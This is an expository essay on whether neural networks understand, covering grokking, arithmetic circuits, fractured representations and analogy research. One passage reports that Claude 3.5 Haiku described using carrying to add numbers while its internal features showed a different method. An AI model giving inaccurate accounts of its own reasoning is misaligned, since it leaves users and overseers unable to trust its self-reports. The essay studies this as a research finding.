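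The orbit model fits this description well. Othello-GPT and the taxi model trained on random walks don't, because researchers have matched the models' features to particular squares and intersections and confirmed the matches with interventions. Duede's caution is still reasonable for networks in general, because a board and a street map each have a fixed set of parts that anyone can list.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

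Ordinary language has no such list, but people agree fairly well on what can and can't happen. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday nonsensical. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for these distinctions inside language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and OLMo. Neuroscience News covered the work in *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, when the researchers were about to present it at a conference in April 2026.

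They used pairs of sentences that differ mainly in plausibility. For each pair, they subtracted the activations at the final full stop of one sentence from those of the other, and then averaged the differences:

v = average of (r₊ − r₋)

If r₊ comes from improbable sentences and r₋ from impossible ones, the direction v separates the two. To classify a new pair, one checks which sentence lies further along v. In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions classified pairs at least as well as the probabilities the model gave to the sentences. According to Neuroscience News, they distinguished even improbable from impossible events about 85% of the time.

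The directions also worked on new kinds of sentence. Lepori and colleagues derived them from sentences about events that break the laws of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, then tested them on events that break the laws of biology, such as being born with two wings. Some test pairs used the same words in a different order, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher, so a model couldn't distinguish them by simple associations between words.

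When people disagreed about a sentence, the models' activations for it tended to be intermediate. Lepori and colleagues fitted a statistical model that used a sentence's position along three of the directions to predict what share of people would call the event possible. With activations from Gemma 2 9B, it predicted 94% for staying awake for five hours, and 100% of people said that was possible. For five days, the prediction was 67% and the actual share was 53%. For five years, they were 25% and 5%. The same method using sentence probabilities predicted between 59% and 63% for all three durations, so it barely distinguished them.

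Earlier research was less encouraging. James Michaelov and colleagues reported in 2025 that the probabilities language models assign don't reliably distinguish impossible from improbable events. *Shades of Zero* (2025), by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, found that probabilities do separate the four categories on average, but that the gap between improbable and impossible appears late in training. These results can all be true, because a sentence's probability also depends on its wording and on how often people mention the events it describes. A model may therefore contain a distinction that its probabilities reflect poorly.

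Lepori told Neuroscience News that the work gives some evidence that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The evidence that they match human judgement is stronger. People's intuitions about physics are often wrong, and a network could learn from text what people find absurd without representing why it can't happen. Testing models on events that seem impossible but aren't would help to separate human judgement from causal constraints. The directions meet the conditions of range and specificity fairly well, but the paper offers only preliminary evidence that they affect what a model writes, so it is too early to say that the models use them.

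### Do all networks converge on one reality?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks with different designs, and even those trained on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of a more real world. If a network trained on photographs and one trained on text arrange concepts in the same way, the obvious explanation is that both have learned the structure of the world their data came from.

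For their main measurement, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to a vision network and the pictures' captions to a language model, then listed the k items closest to each item in each network. The score is the average share of these nearest neighbours that the two lists have in common. If k is 10 and the lists share three items on average, the score is 0.3. They found that better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the highest scores were only about 0.16. They left open whether the gap between that and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

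The Othello experiments support the idea less than they first seem to. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. But Othello has one board and one set of rules, and a network can hardly predict legal moves well without tracking the board and following the rules. Agreement in such a case shows that the task required a particular representation. For most of the world, a network has far more options for what to represent, as the orbit model's invented forces show.

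Some of the measured agreement may also come from the measure itself. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that common similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks, even when real agreement doesn't. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. Similarly, only some dimensions recurred widely in Hebart's comparison of vision networks.

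Even if networks learn similar features, that would not show that the features match reality. Both networks in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment learned the same invisible patterns, which may come as much from how people take and store photographs as from cats and dogs. Networks trained on overlapping parts of the internet will likewise learn the same conventions and mistakes. Comparing a network trained on photographs with one trained on text is a better test because their data have different flaws, but people often choose what to photograph and what to write about for the same reasons.

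## Do networks learn general rules or many local tricks?

A network can represent the right things and still have no general way of using them. Othello-GPT, for example, seems to compute its accurate representation of the board using many separate local rules. Arithmetic is a good place to look for a general rule, because people know the rule and can compare it with what a network does.

### Grokking

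According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher forgot to stop a training run before going on vacation. The network had memorised its training examples long before, but with the extra training it had also learned to answer questions it had never seen. Alethea Power and colleagues described the effect in 2022 and called it grokking, after the novelist Robert Heinlein's invented word for deep understanding.

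Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers below 113 and subtracting 113 if the total reaches it. A clock does the same with 12, so nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113) and was tested on the rest. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on the test questions. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test questions rose to nearly 100%.

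The trained network maps each number a to a point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

The network has only the sines and cosines to work with, so it adds the angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

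cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 9 and 5, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then gives each candidate answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer. On the clock, 2 scores cos 360° = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

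With one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. If there were 113 numbers on the circle, it would score 1 and they would score 0.998. A second frequency widens the gap. On the 12-hour clock, if each hour takes up 150° instead of 30°, the right answer, 2, still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the two sets of scores gives 2 a total of 2, while 1 and 3 get 0 and no other number gets more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies.

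They tested this explanation by replacing 433 of the 512 units in the network's MLP layer with simple expressions in sines and cosines of a single frequency. This raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%.

This is the best available case of a network learning a principle. The procedure is compact, it works on thousands of questions that were not in the training data, and researchers understand it well enough to substitute their own formulas. It fits what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, in which a circuit connects many facts by a rule. But the principle applies to a very narrow domain. The network has no way to represent 114, and the task did not require it to learn that nine hours is longer than five.

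### Before the sudden improvement

Because they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could track its growth during training. They removed the five frequencies from the output to test how well the network answered the training questions from memory alone, and kept only those frequencies to test the rule alone. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. The circuit for the rule developed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, although accuracy on new questions barely changed. That accuracy improved afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

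The circuit therefore existed well before the network's answers showed it. Someone who tested the network only on new questions at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had learned nothing general.

The memorised answers disappeared because of weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Memorising requires larger weights than the circuit, so weight decay favoured the circuit once it worked. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never grokked. With enough training examples, they learned the rule without the long delay. Whether a network learns a rule thus depends partly on how strongly training penalises memorising.

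*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates pictures by removing noise. The model also groks modular addition when the numbers are given as pictures, using periodic features and the same trigonometric identities.

### The pizza method

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some used another method. The identities above require multiplying a feature of one number by a feature of the other, which attention makes possible. When the researchers held attention constant, the network still placed the numbers on a circle, but then took the midpoint between the two being added.

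On the clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies halfway between the centre and 7. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, lies towards 1. In fact, every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the straight line through 1 and 7, and every other answer has a line of its own. The network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. These regions look like slices of a pizza, and the resulting score is

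|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 9 and 5 it is 0.5, so the right answer still gets the highest score, though by a smaller margin. For 10 and 4, which are on opposite sides of the clock, it is zero, so every answer gets the same score. The method can't distinguish 10 + 4 from 11 + 5, because both midpoints are at the centre.

No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but pairs that come close still cause errors. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one of its circles, it was right 32.8% of the time. With three circles it was right 91.4% of the time, because pairs nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. A network with ordinary attention, which used the clock method, needed only three circles to be right every time.

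Both methods depend on the fact that modular addition works like rotation, so both networks have learned something true about the task. But the pizza network is reliable only because several flawed copies of its method compensate for each other, which is rather like a collection of tricks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a theorem about when a set of remainders is enough to identify a number. For example, 2 is the only hour on a clock that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. In the networks, each frequency narrows down the answer, and together the frequencies identify it. If so, a network can follow one rule at this level of description while combining partial methods at a lower one.

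Researchers can also overlook a general rule if their method of analysis doesn't suit it. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that this apparent disorder comes from a method of analysis designed for addition. Multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents if the numbers are written as powers of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 3² is 2, 3⁴ is 4 and 3⁶ is 1, so 2 times 4 is 3² times 3⁴, which is 3⁶, or 1. When the network is analysed in terms of these exponents, its internal representation uses few frequencies and its units fall into clear groups.

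### How language models do arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four ordinary language models, released between 2021 and 2024, answer questions like "226 − 68 =". These models were not trained on one small table of sums until they grokked. The study mainly used Llama 3 8B, which treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token. A few parts of its attention layers copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the final position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. Only about 200 units in each of these MLP layers, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were necessary.

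Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important units to simple patterns, which they call heuristics. One unit is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features of a single number, such as whether it is even. None of the units works out 226 − 68 by itself, but each slightly raises the score of 158, and together they make it the model's answer.

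Such hints could together identify a number. Suppose one unit favours answers between 150 and 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two allow 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. The clock network worked in much the same way, with each frequency narrowing down the answer.

The researchers checked that the model uses these heuristics by switching them off. Removing all the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the questions where it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other questions. Removing units from all the heuristics that applied to a question lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of units from unrelated heuristics.

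The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. Pure memorisation is implausible because there are about 500,000 additions of whole numbers with an answer no greater than 1,000. The researchers identified 3,200 important units for addition, which is far too few if each stores one sum. But the method isn't fully reliable. On average, more heuristics applied to the questions the model got wrong than to those it got right, though together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

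In Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, the heuristics built up gradually from the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic. There was no sign that they replaced an earlier method or gave way to a general rule later. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which read numbers one digit at a time might learn something different, because the method taught in school works on separate digits. The researchers also chose the categories of heuristic themselves, so they could have missed a more unified description of the same units, as happened with modular multiplication.

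Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, also examined how it adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits and has stored the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the two paths give the right answer.

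This method is better than the word "heuristic" suggests, because the last digit always determines the answer if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. But longer numbers require a proportionally more accurate estimate. It can be several per cent off for two-digit numbers, while for seven-digit numbers it must be right to within a few parts in a million. Carrying, as taught in school, avoids this problem because it deals with one column at a time.

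When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its output described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no sign of these steps in its features. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add as training adjusted its weights, and nothing made its explanation match its method. So a model's description of its own method is weak evidence about whether it uses a rule.

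The last-digit feature was surprisingly general. The model has memorised one small sum and can apply it even where the text contains no plus sign. The feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. It also helped the model predict the year of an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995, so the model again needed to add a 6 and a 9. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

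### Two skulls

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that networks often lack that kind of reuse. They propose that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured when a network splits one concept into redundant pieces and uses different ones in different contexts. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated portrait also changes the leaves in the background. They compare such representations to badly organised software, where programmers have copied the same code into many files and altered it slightly each time.

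Their main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. The network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel draws the picture, and plotting one unit's activation at every pixel gives an image of everything that unit does. Researchers can therefore inspect the behaviour of the whole network, which is impossible with a language model.

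One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favourites from sets of 15. The program then made small random changes to the networks behind the chosen pictures. After many generations, someone had bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same structure, gave it random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

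The units in the Picbreeder network are mostly symmetrical from early on, and some correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the left and right sides are different patchworks until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, this could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense and almost always broke the symmetry. They conclude that the trained network draws a symmetrical skull without representing symmetry.

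Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might look orderly if its activations were described differently, as the multiplication networks did. They divided up the activations another way, and they also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of description. The difference between the networks remained in both tests.

A more serious problem is that the trained network never had to generalise. It received the correct colour for every pixel, so learning that the left side predicts the right would have helped it little. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on only 30% of the sums, and weight decay penalised memorising them. A fairer test would be to hide part of the skull during training and check whether the network can fill it in. The experiment shows that a badly organised network can produce a perfect output, but not how often this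 happens when the training data has gaps.

### From skulls to large models

Kumar and colleagues worry that fracture would hurt large models where data is scarce. If a model used separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, learning a better method in one subject wouldn't improve the other. A model could also apply a principle in well-covered subjects but fail to apply it at the edge of human knowledge, where little text exists.

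Kumar and colleagues' first example is GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Asked for the total of three pencils, two pens and four erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. Asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten in all three. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that it used different algorithms for different objects. But the answers alone can't distinguish this from a single mechanism for addition that received a garbled input when the question was about birds. The taxi model in Manhattan similarly had a good map but still made wrong turns because its features interfered with each other.

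Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model may be fractured even if its answers no longer show it, as the skull network is. That is possible, but then only evidence from inside large models can support the hypothesis. The last-digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is internal evidence against it, since the model uses the same feature for sums, tables and citations. But this is weak evidence, because it concerns one feature in one model. The claim that large language models are pervasively fractured is still a conjecture, based mainly on an analogy with networks that draw single pictures.

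### A remedy for fracture

If fracture comes from the way people train networks, a change in training might reduce it. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, propose a second network that they call a unified factored organizer, or UFO. (Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull study.) The second network learns to compress the main network's activations and reconstruct them. The main network then has two goals during training, which in outline are

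total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the importance of the second goal. Regular patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones, so this encourages the main network to solve its task with regular activations. When Sheppard and colleagues trained a network to draw a butterfly this way, its units respected the butterfly's symmetry better than those of an ordinary network.

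They also tested the method on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. In one run with weight decay alone, a transformer learned its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on new ones. With the best version of the UFO added, the median number of steps over eight random starting points was about 12 times lower than with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the reduction could exceed 100-fold.

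This is encouraging evidence that regular activations help a network find a rule. But the factor of 12 is for the fastest of several versions, and it counts only the main transformer's steps, not the computation needed to train the second network. The ordinary transformer also found the rule eventually, so the experiment shows faster learning. We don't yet know whether large models trained this way would be less fractured.

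### Systematic but fractured

Freeborn thinks that networks can understand a subject and that their understanding is usually fractured. On his definition, a system S systematically understands a property p of a target T to the extent that

- S contains a part M that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T;
- M systematically tracks p without memorising it;
- bridge principles connect the terms of M to those of T;
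- S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

The modular addition network meets these conditions for the sum of two numbers modulo 113. Its circles are the model, and it uses the identities to derive the answer. The bridge principles are the fixed steps that turn numbers into tokens and the highest score into an answer. Freeborn requires such steps to be part of the working system, so a researcher can't make a network understand by adding a probe afterwards.

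To distinguish learning from memorising, he uses the idea of description length. A hypothesis H captures something real in the data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, L(D) is the length of the data written out in full, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. Writing out every answer modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule for producing them fits on one line. The comparison has to be with a description of what the network does and not with its raw weights, of which this small transformer has over 200,000. Freeborn adds that compression isn't enough, because a network that relies on texture also compresses its training data. What it learns must also survive changes that don't affect p.

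By this standard, the heuristics in Llama 3 are more than memorisation, because a few thousand units handle hundreds of thousands of sums. But they fall short of what Freeborn regards as the scientific ideal, in which a few principles explain a wide range of cases. His fractured understanding hypothesis is that networks usually fall short in this way. Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject, their knowledge isn't explicitly derived from anything more basic, and their competence is spread over fragments that each work locally. He cites an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network on only even numbers to repeat the number it received. The network worked for nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones.

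Freeborn's fragments differ slightly from Kumar and colleagues' fractures, and the difference affects how much we should worry about each. When several partial methods work on the same question, as in the pizza network or in Claude's addition, one can make up for another's weakness, so redundancy makes the network more reliable. When a network uses separate methods for separate contexts, as Kumar and colleagues suspect GPT-3 did with pencils and chickens, the method that works in one context doesn't correct failures in the other.

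Beckmann and Queloz think such mixtures of mechanisms affect how far people can trust a model. A correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it, so a model that has answered ten questions with a sound circuit may answer the eleventh with a rule of thumb.

### People take shortcuts too

People would fail a test that required one unified method for everything. Many would add 36 and 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1, and nearly everyone has memorised that 6 and 9 make 15. Freeborn gives the example of a physicist who catches a ball by adjusting to its flight in a fraction of a second, without solving Newton's equations. He calls this tacit understanding and suspects that most human understanding is of this kind. If he is right, a network that uses shortcuts and can't describe them correctly could still understand.

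How a network fails is better evidence. A child who needs paper to add seven-digit numbers may still understand addition. If she could add pencils but consistently got chickens wrong, a teacher would doubt that she understood it. The weakness in Claude's method of combining an estimate with a last digit should resemble the child's trouble with seven-digit numbers, because it depends on the size of the numbers, which does make addition harder. GPT-3's mistake depended on something unrelated to addition.

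People who understand addition can also connect their methods. Someone who uses a shortcut can check the answer by carrying and explain why both methods agree. A language model may also have both methods, since it can write out a long sum column by column, using each written digit in the next step. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, the researchers found nothing linking that description to the features that had produced 95. This missing connection counts against the model's understanding of addition more than the shortcuts do.

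## Can networks reason by analogy and abstract relations?

People often make sense of something unfamiliar by comparing it with something they know. An analogy matches the relations within one subject to the relations within another, even if the things look nothing alike. In the old comparison of an atom to the solar system, electrons are like planets because they circle something much heavier.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, designed letter puzzles that isolate the skill of reasoning by analogy. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people answer ijl. They match the letters by position, see that c became the next letter of the alphabet, and do the same to k. Someone who just replaced the last letter with d would answer ijd. The puzzles get harder as the two strings become less alike. For iijjkk, the natural answer is iijjll, which requires treating each pair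 as a single letter.

### The compost heap and the atom bomb

Hinton often gives a less tidy example. He asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. By his account, it answered that the two work on very different scales of time and energy but are both chain reactions. A hotter heap produces heat faster, and a bomb with more free neutrons produces neutrons faster. Very roughly, both follow

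dx/dt = kx

where x is the number of neutrons or the heap's warmth above its surroundings, and k sets the speed of growth. Only the meaning of x and the size of k differ, so this is an analogy in the strict sense.

Hinton explains analogy in networks as a result of compression. A model has to fit an enormous amount of knowledge into a limited number of connections, and it can save space by storing what different processes have in common only once. This is a reason to expect some analogies inside a network, but it doesn't let us predict how many. Llama 3 also compressed its arithmetic, but it learned a large collection of rules of thumb rather than one procedure.

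GPT-4 stated a relation that compost and bombs share, although they have almost nothing else in common, but it may have learned that relation in training rather than worked it out when Hinton asked. Gardening texts explain that compost heats itself, physics texts describe a nuclear explosion as a chain reaction, and something in the training data may already compare the two. Testing the model on many unfamiliar pairs would give better evidence, especially if the right answer for some pairs is that no good analogy exists. Researchers could also ask it to extend the analogy, for example by identifying what in a nuclear reactor corresponds to spreading out an overheated compost heap. To test the mechanism, they would look for a feature for self-feeding growth that is active in both cases, then suppress it and see whether the answer gets worse. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4 because OpenAI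 hasn't released its weights.

### A shuffled alphabet

Letter puzzles are easier to control, and they became the subject of a long dispute about OpenAI's earlier models. For *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu wrote new puzzles and gave them to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 did better than the average student and tended to do badly on the same kinds of puzzle as the students. It also did well on puzzles that moved from letters to words. For example, given that abc becomes abd, the solver had to change "cold cool warm" in the same way, presumably to "cold cool hot". The three researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged without direct training.

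The alphabet appears in its usual order many times in any large collection of text, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, changed the puzzles slightly and used an invented alphabet. GPT-3's accuracy dropped, while people's stayed high.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this more thoroughly. They moved between 2 and 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet beside each puzzle. For example, if the alphabet begins a, u, c, d, e, the successor of a is u. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest puzzles, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, but the models did much worse with the strange ones. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles,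 where people also did badly.

Webb and his co-authors replied that the new alphabets test something besides analogy. Finding the successor of a letter in an unfamiliar order requires locating the letter in a list, and language models are known to be bad at counting through lists. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. Without being told to, it used code only to find the positions of letters, and it then solved the puzzles about as well as people. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Of the mistakes GPT-4 made with code, 46% followed a valid but less abstract rule, similar to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found among people's mistakes.

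The reply explains much of the failure with new alphabets. It also fits Hodel and West's results, because GPT-3 stayed accurate at removing a repeated letter, which doesn't require finding a new letter in the alphabet. But Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets. So trouble with counting can't easily explain every failure on puzzles that involve a single step along the alphabet.

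It explains even less about another of their tests, which used grids of digits such as this one:

- 2 3 4
- 3 4 5
- 4 5 ?

When the gap was always in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 solved 81% of these digit grids and people solved 72%. When Lewis and Mitchell put the gap in other places, people's accuracy rose slightly to 77% and GPT-4's fell to 48%. GPT-4 could locate the gap, at least in a simple grid, and the problems involved no alphabet. A gap at the end may be easier for a language model because filling it resembles predicting the next token. Webb and colleagues had presented the digit grids as their best evidence of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, so this result weakens their case more than the shuffled-alphabet results do.

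*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models on analogy puzzles in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The children and adults easily applied their method to the unfamiliar alphabets, but the models did not. Success on the Latin alphabet was therefore a poor guide to whether a model of that period had the general skill.

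These findings all concern models that have since been replaced, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason in writing before they answer. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several of those, which scored between 83% and 91% on analogy questions and between 73% and 78% on deduction. The result rules out a general inability to answer analogy questions, but it doesn't settle the old dispute because the test didn't use letter puzzles with shuffled alphabets. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a review, notes that Claude 3 had already matched people on one analogy task with meaningful content, and warns that a single experimental design proves little.

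### John loves Mary

Solving the analogy between abc and ijk requires a rule with a blank in it, such as "replace the last letter, whatever it is, with its successor". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks have no proper way to represent such rules. They started from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity, and thought that any theory of the mind has to explain it.

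A system of symbols easily explains why someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The thought has separate parts for John, loving and Mary, and each part keeps its meaning when it changes position, so a system that can combine them in one order can combine them in the other. In a network without such parts, one unit could stand for "John loves Mary" and a different unit for "Mary loves John". The network might learn both, but nothing in its design would prevent it from learning only one. If a network does have reusable parts and operations that depend on how they are arranged, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it merely implements a symbol system. The symbols would then explain its thinking better than its units would, much as a program explains what a computer does better than its transistors do.

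People who defend networks can accept the second possibility. If training alone leads a network to develop reusable parts, that supports the claim that it understands something, even though it weakens the case for replacing symbols with networks as a theory of the mind. The remaining disagreement is over whether systematicity must come from a system's design or can be learned.

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed in *Nature* that learning can produce a good deal of systematic generalization. In their small invented language, some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. Another word swaps whatever comes before and after it. Twenty-five people saw a few examples and then interpreted new combinations. They gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time.

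Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of such languages, changing the meanings of the words each time. Memorising that "dax" means red was useless, because it might mean blue or "three times" in the next language. The network could succeed only by working out the meanings from the examples it was given. After training, with its weights fixed, it interpreted new combinations about as systematically as people did. It also made some of the same mistakes, such as translating every word as exactly one circle.

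This is strong evidence against the view that networks need built-in symbols to combine parts systematically. But Lake and Baroni designed the training to teach this skill, and the network still failed on kinds of generalisation it hadn't practised, such as producing outputs longer than any it had seen. Fodor and Pylyshyn could also say that the training had produced a symbol system, and nobody can tell from the network's answers alone whether it had.

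### Variables inside a language model

In 2025 Yukang Yang and colleagues, including Taylor Webb, looked for something like symbols inside ordinary language models. They used patterns such as these:

- cat sun cat
- pen leaf pen
- hat jar …

The next word should be "hat" because the examples follow the pattern ABA. If they had followed ABB, it would be "jar". The words are unrelated, so the model has to rely on which positions hold the same word rather than on what the words mean.

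Yang and colleagues found that the models did this in three stages, each using different attention heads. An attention layer has several heads, each of which moves its own information between tokens. In the early layers, some heads turn each token into a variable based on its relation to the tokens around it. The first and third words of "cat sun cat" both become A, and the second becomes B. In the middle layers, other heads continue the pattern using only the variables, so that A and B are followed by A. In later layers, a third group of heads finds the word that A stands for on the current line and raises the probability of "hat".

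Yang and colleagues tested this account by copying the outputs of particular heads from one prompt into another that followed a different rule or used different words. The model's answers changed as expected from each stage's proposed role. They found signs of the same mechanism in 13 models, and in letter puzzles and word analogies as well as these simple patterns.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) follows this up in smaller models, including one with four billion parameters. It argues that the circuit is already present with few examples in the prompt and that further examples strengthen it. With two examples, the models could mostly replace the last letter of a string with its successor, as in abc to abd. They did much worse at replacing the first letter with its predecessor, as in bcd to acd. One model, Gemma, reproduced the unchanged last letter every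 time but got the changed first letter right in only 23.6% of cases.

Gemma seems to have identified which letter to leave unchanged but been unable to go backwards through the alphabet, which many people also find harder than going forwards. A network may therefore have a general way of handling variables but apply some relations unreliably. Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect a system with the concept of a successor to have the concept of a predecessor too. On this evidence, language models develop something like symbols, but without the systematicity that symbols were supposed to guarantee. The experiments also used very short patterns, so they don't show that the same mechanism can handle a sentence like "John thinks that Mary loves the man who left", where one structure contains another.

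### When all the rules reverse

A learner who has grasped an abstract relation should also be able to revise many expectations at once. Zeng and Wang (2026) tested this in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* using four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". The correct response to each word was either "left" or "right", and from time to time all the correct responses reversed without warning. A learner who had noticed that the responses always reverse together could change all four after a single mistake, while one who had memorised four separate pairs would have to relearn each one.

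Some language models made this inference, and larger ones made it more often, but people made it more often still. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because Zeng and Wang excluded the 17 of their 58 human participants whose accuracy over the whole session was below 80%, whereas the models only had to do better than chance just before the reversals.

The more interesting result concerns the models' activations. Let h(s, 1) be the activations for word s before a reversal and h(s, 2) those for the same word afterwards. The effect of the reversal on that word is

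d_s = h(s, 2) − h(s, 1)

If the network represents the reversal separately from the words, d_s should point in roughly the same direction for "baf" as for "teq". Zeng and Wang measured this with the cosine of the angle between two such directions:

cos θ = (d_s · d_t) / (‖d_s‖ ‖d_t‖)

This is 1 if the directions are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The idea also gives a geometric picture of analogy. If the step from "baf before" to "baf after" is the same as the step from "teq before" to "teq after", the four points form a parallelogram.

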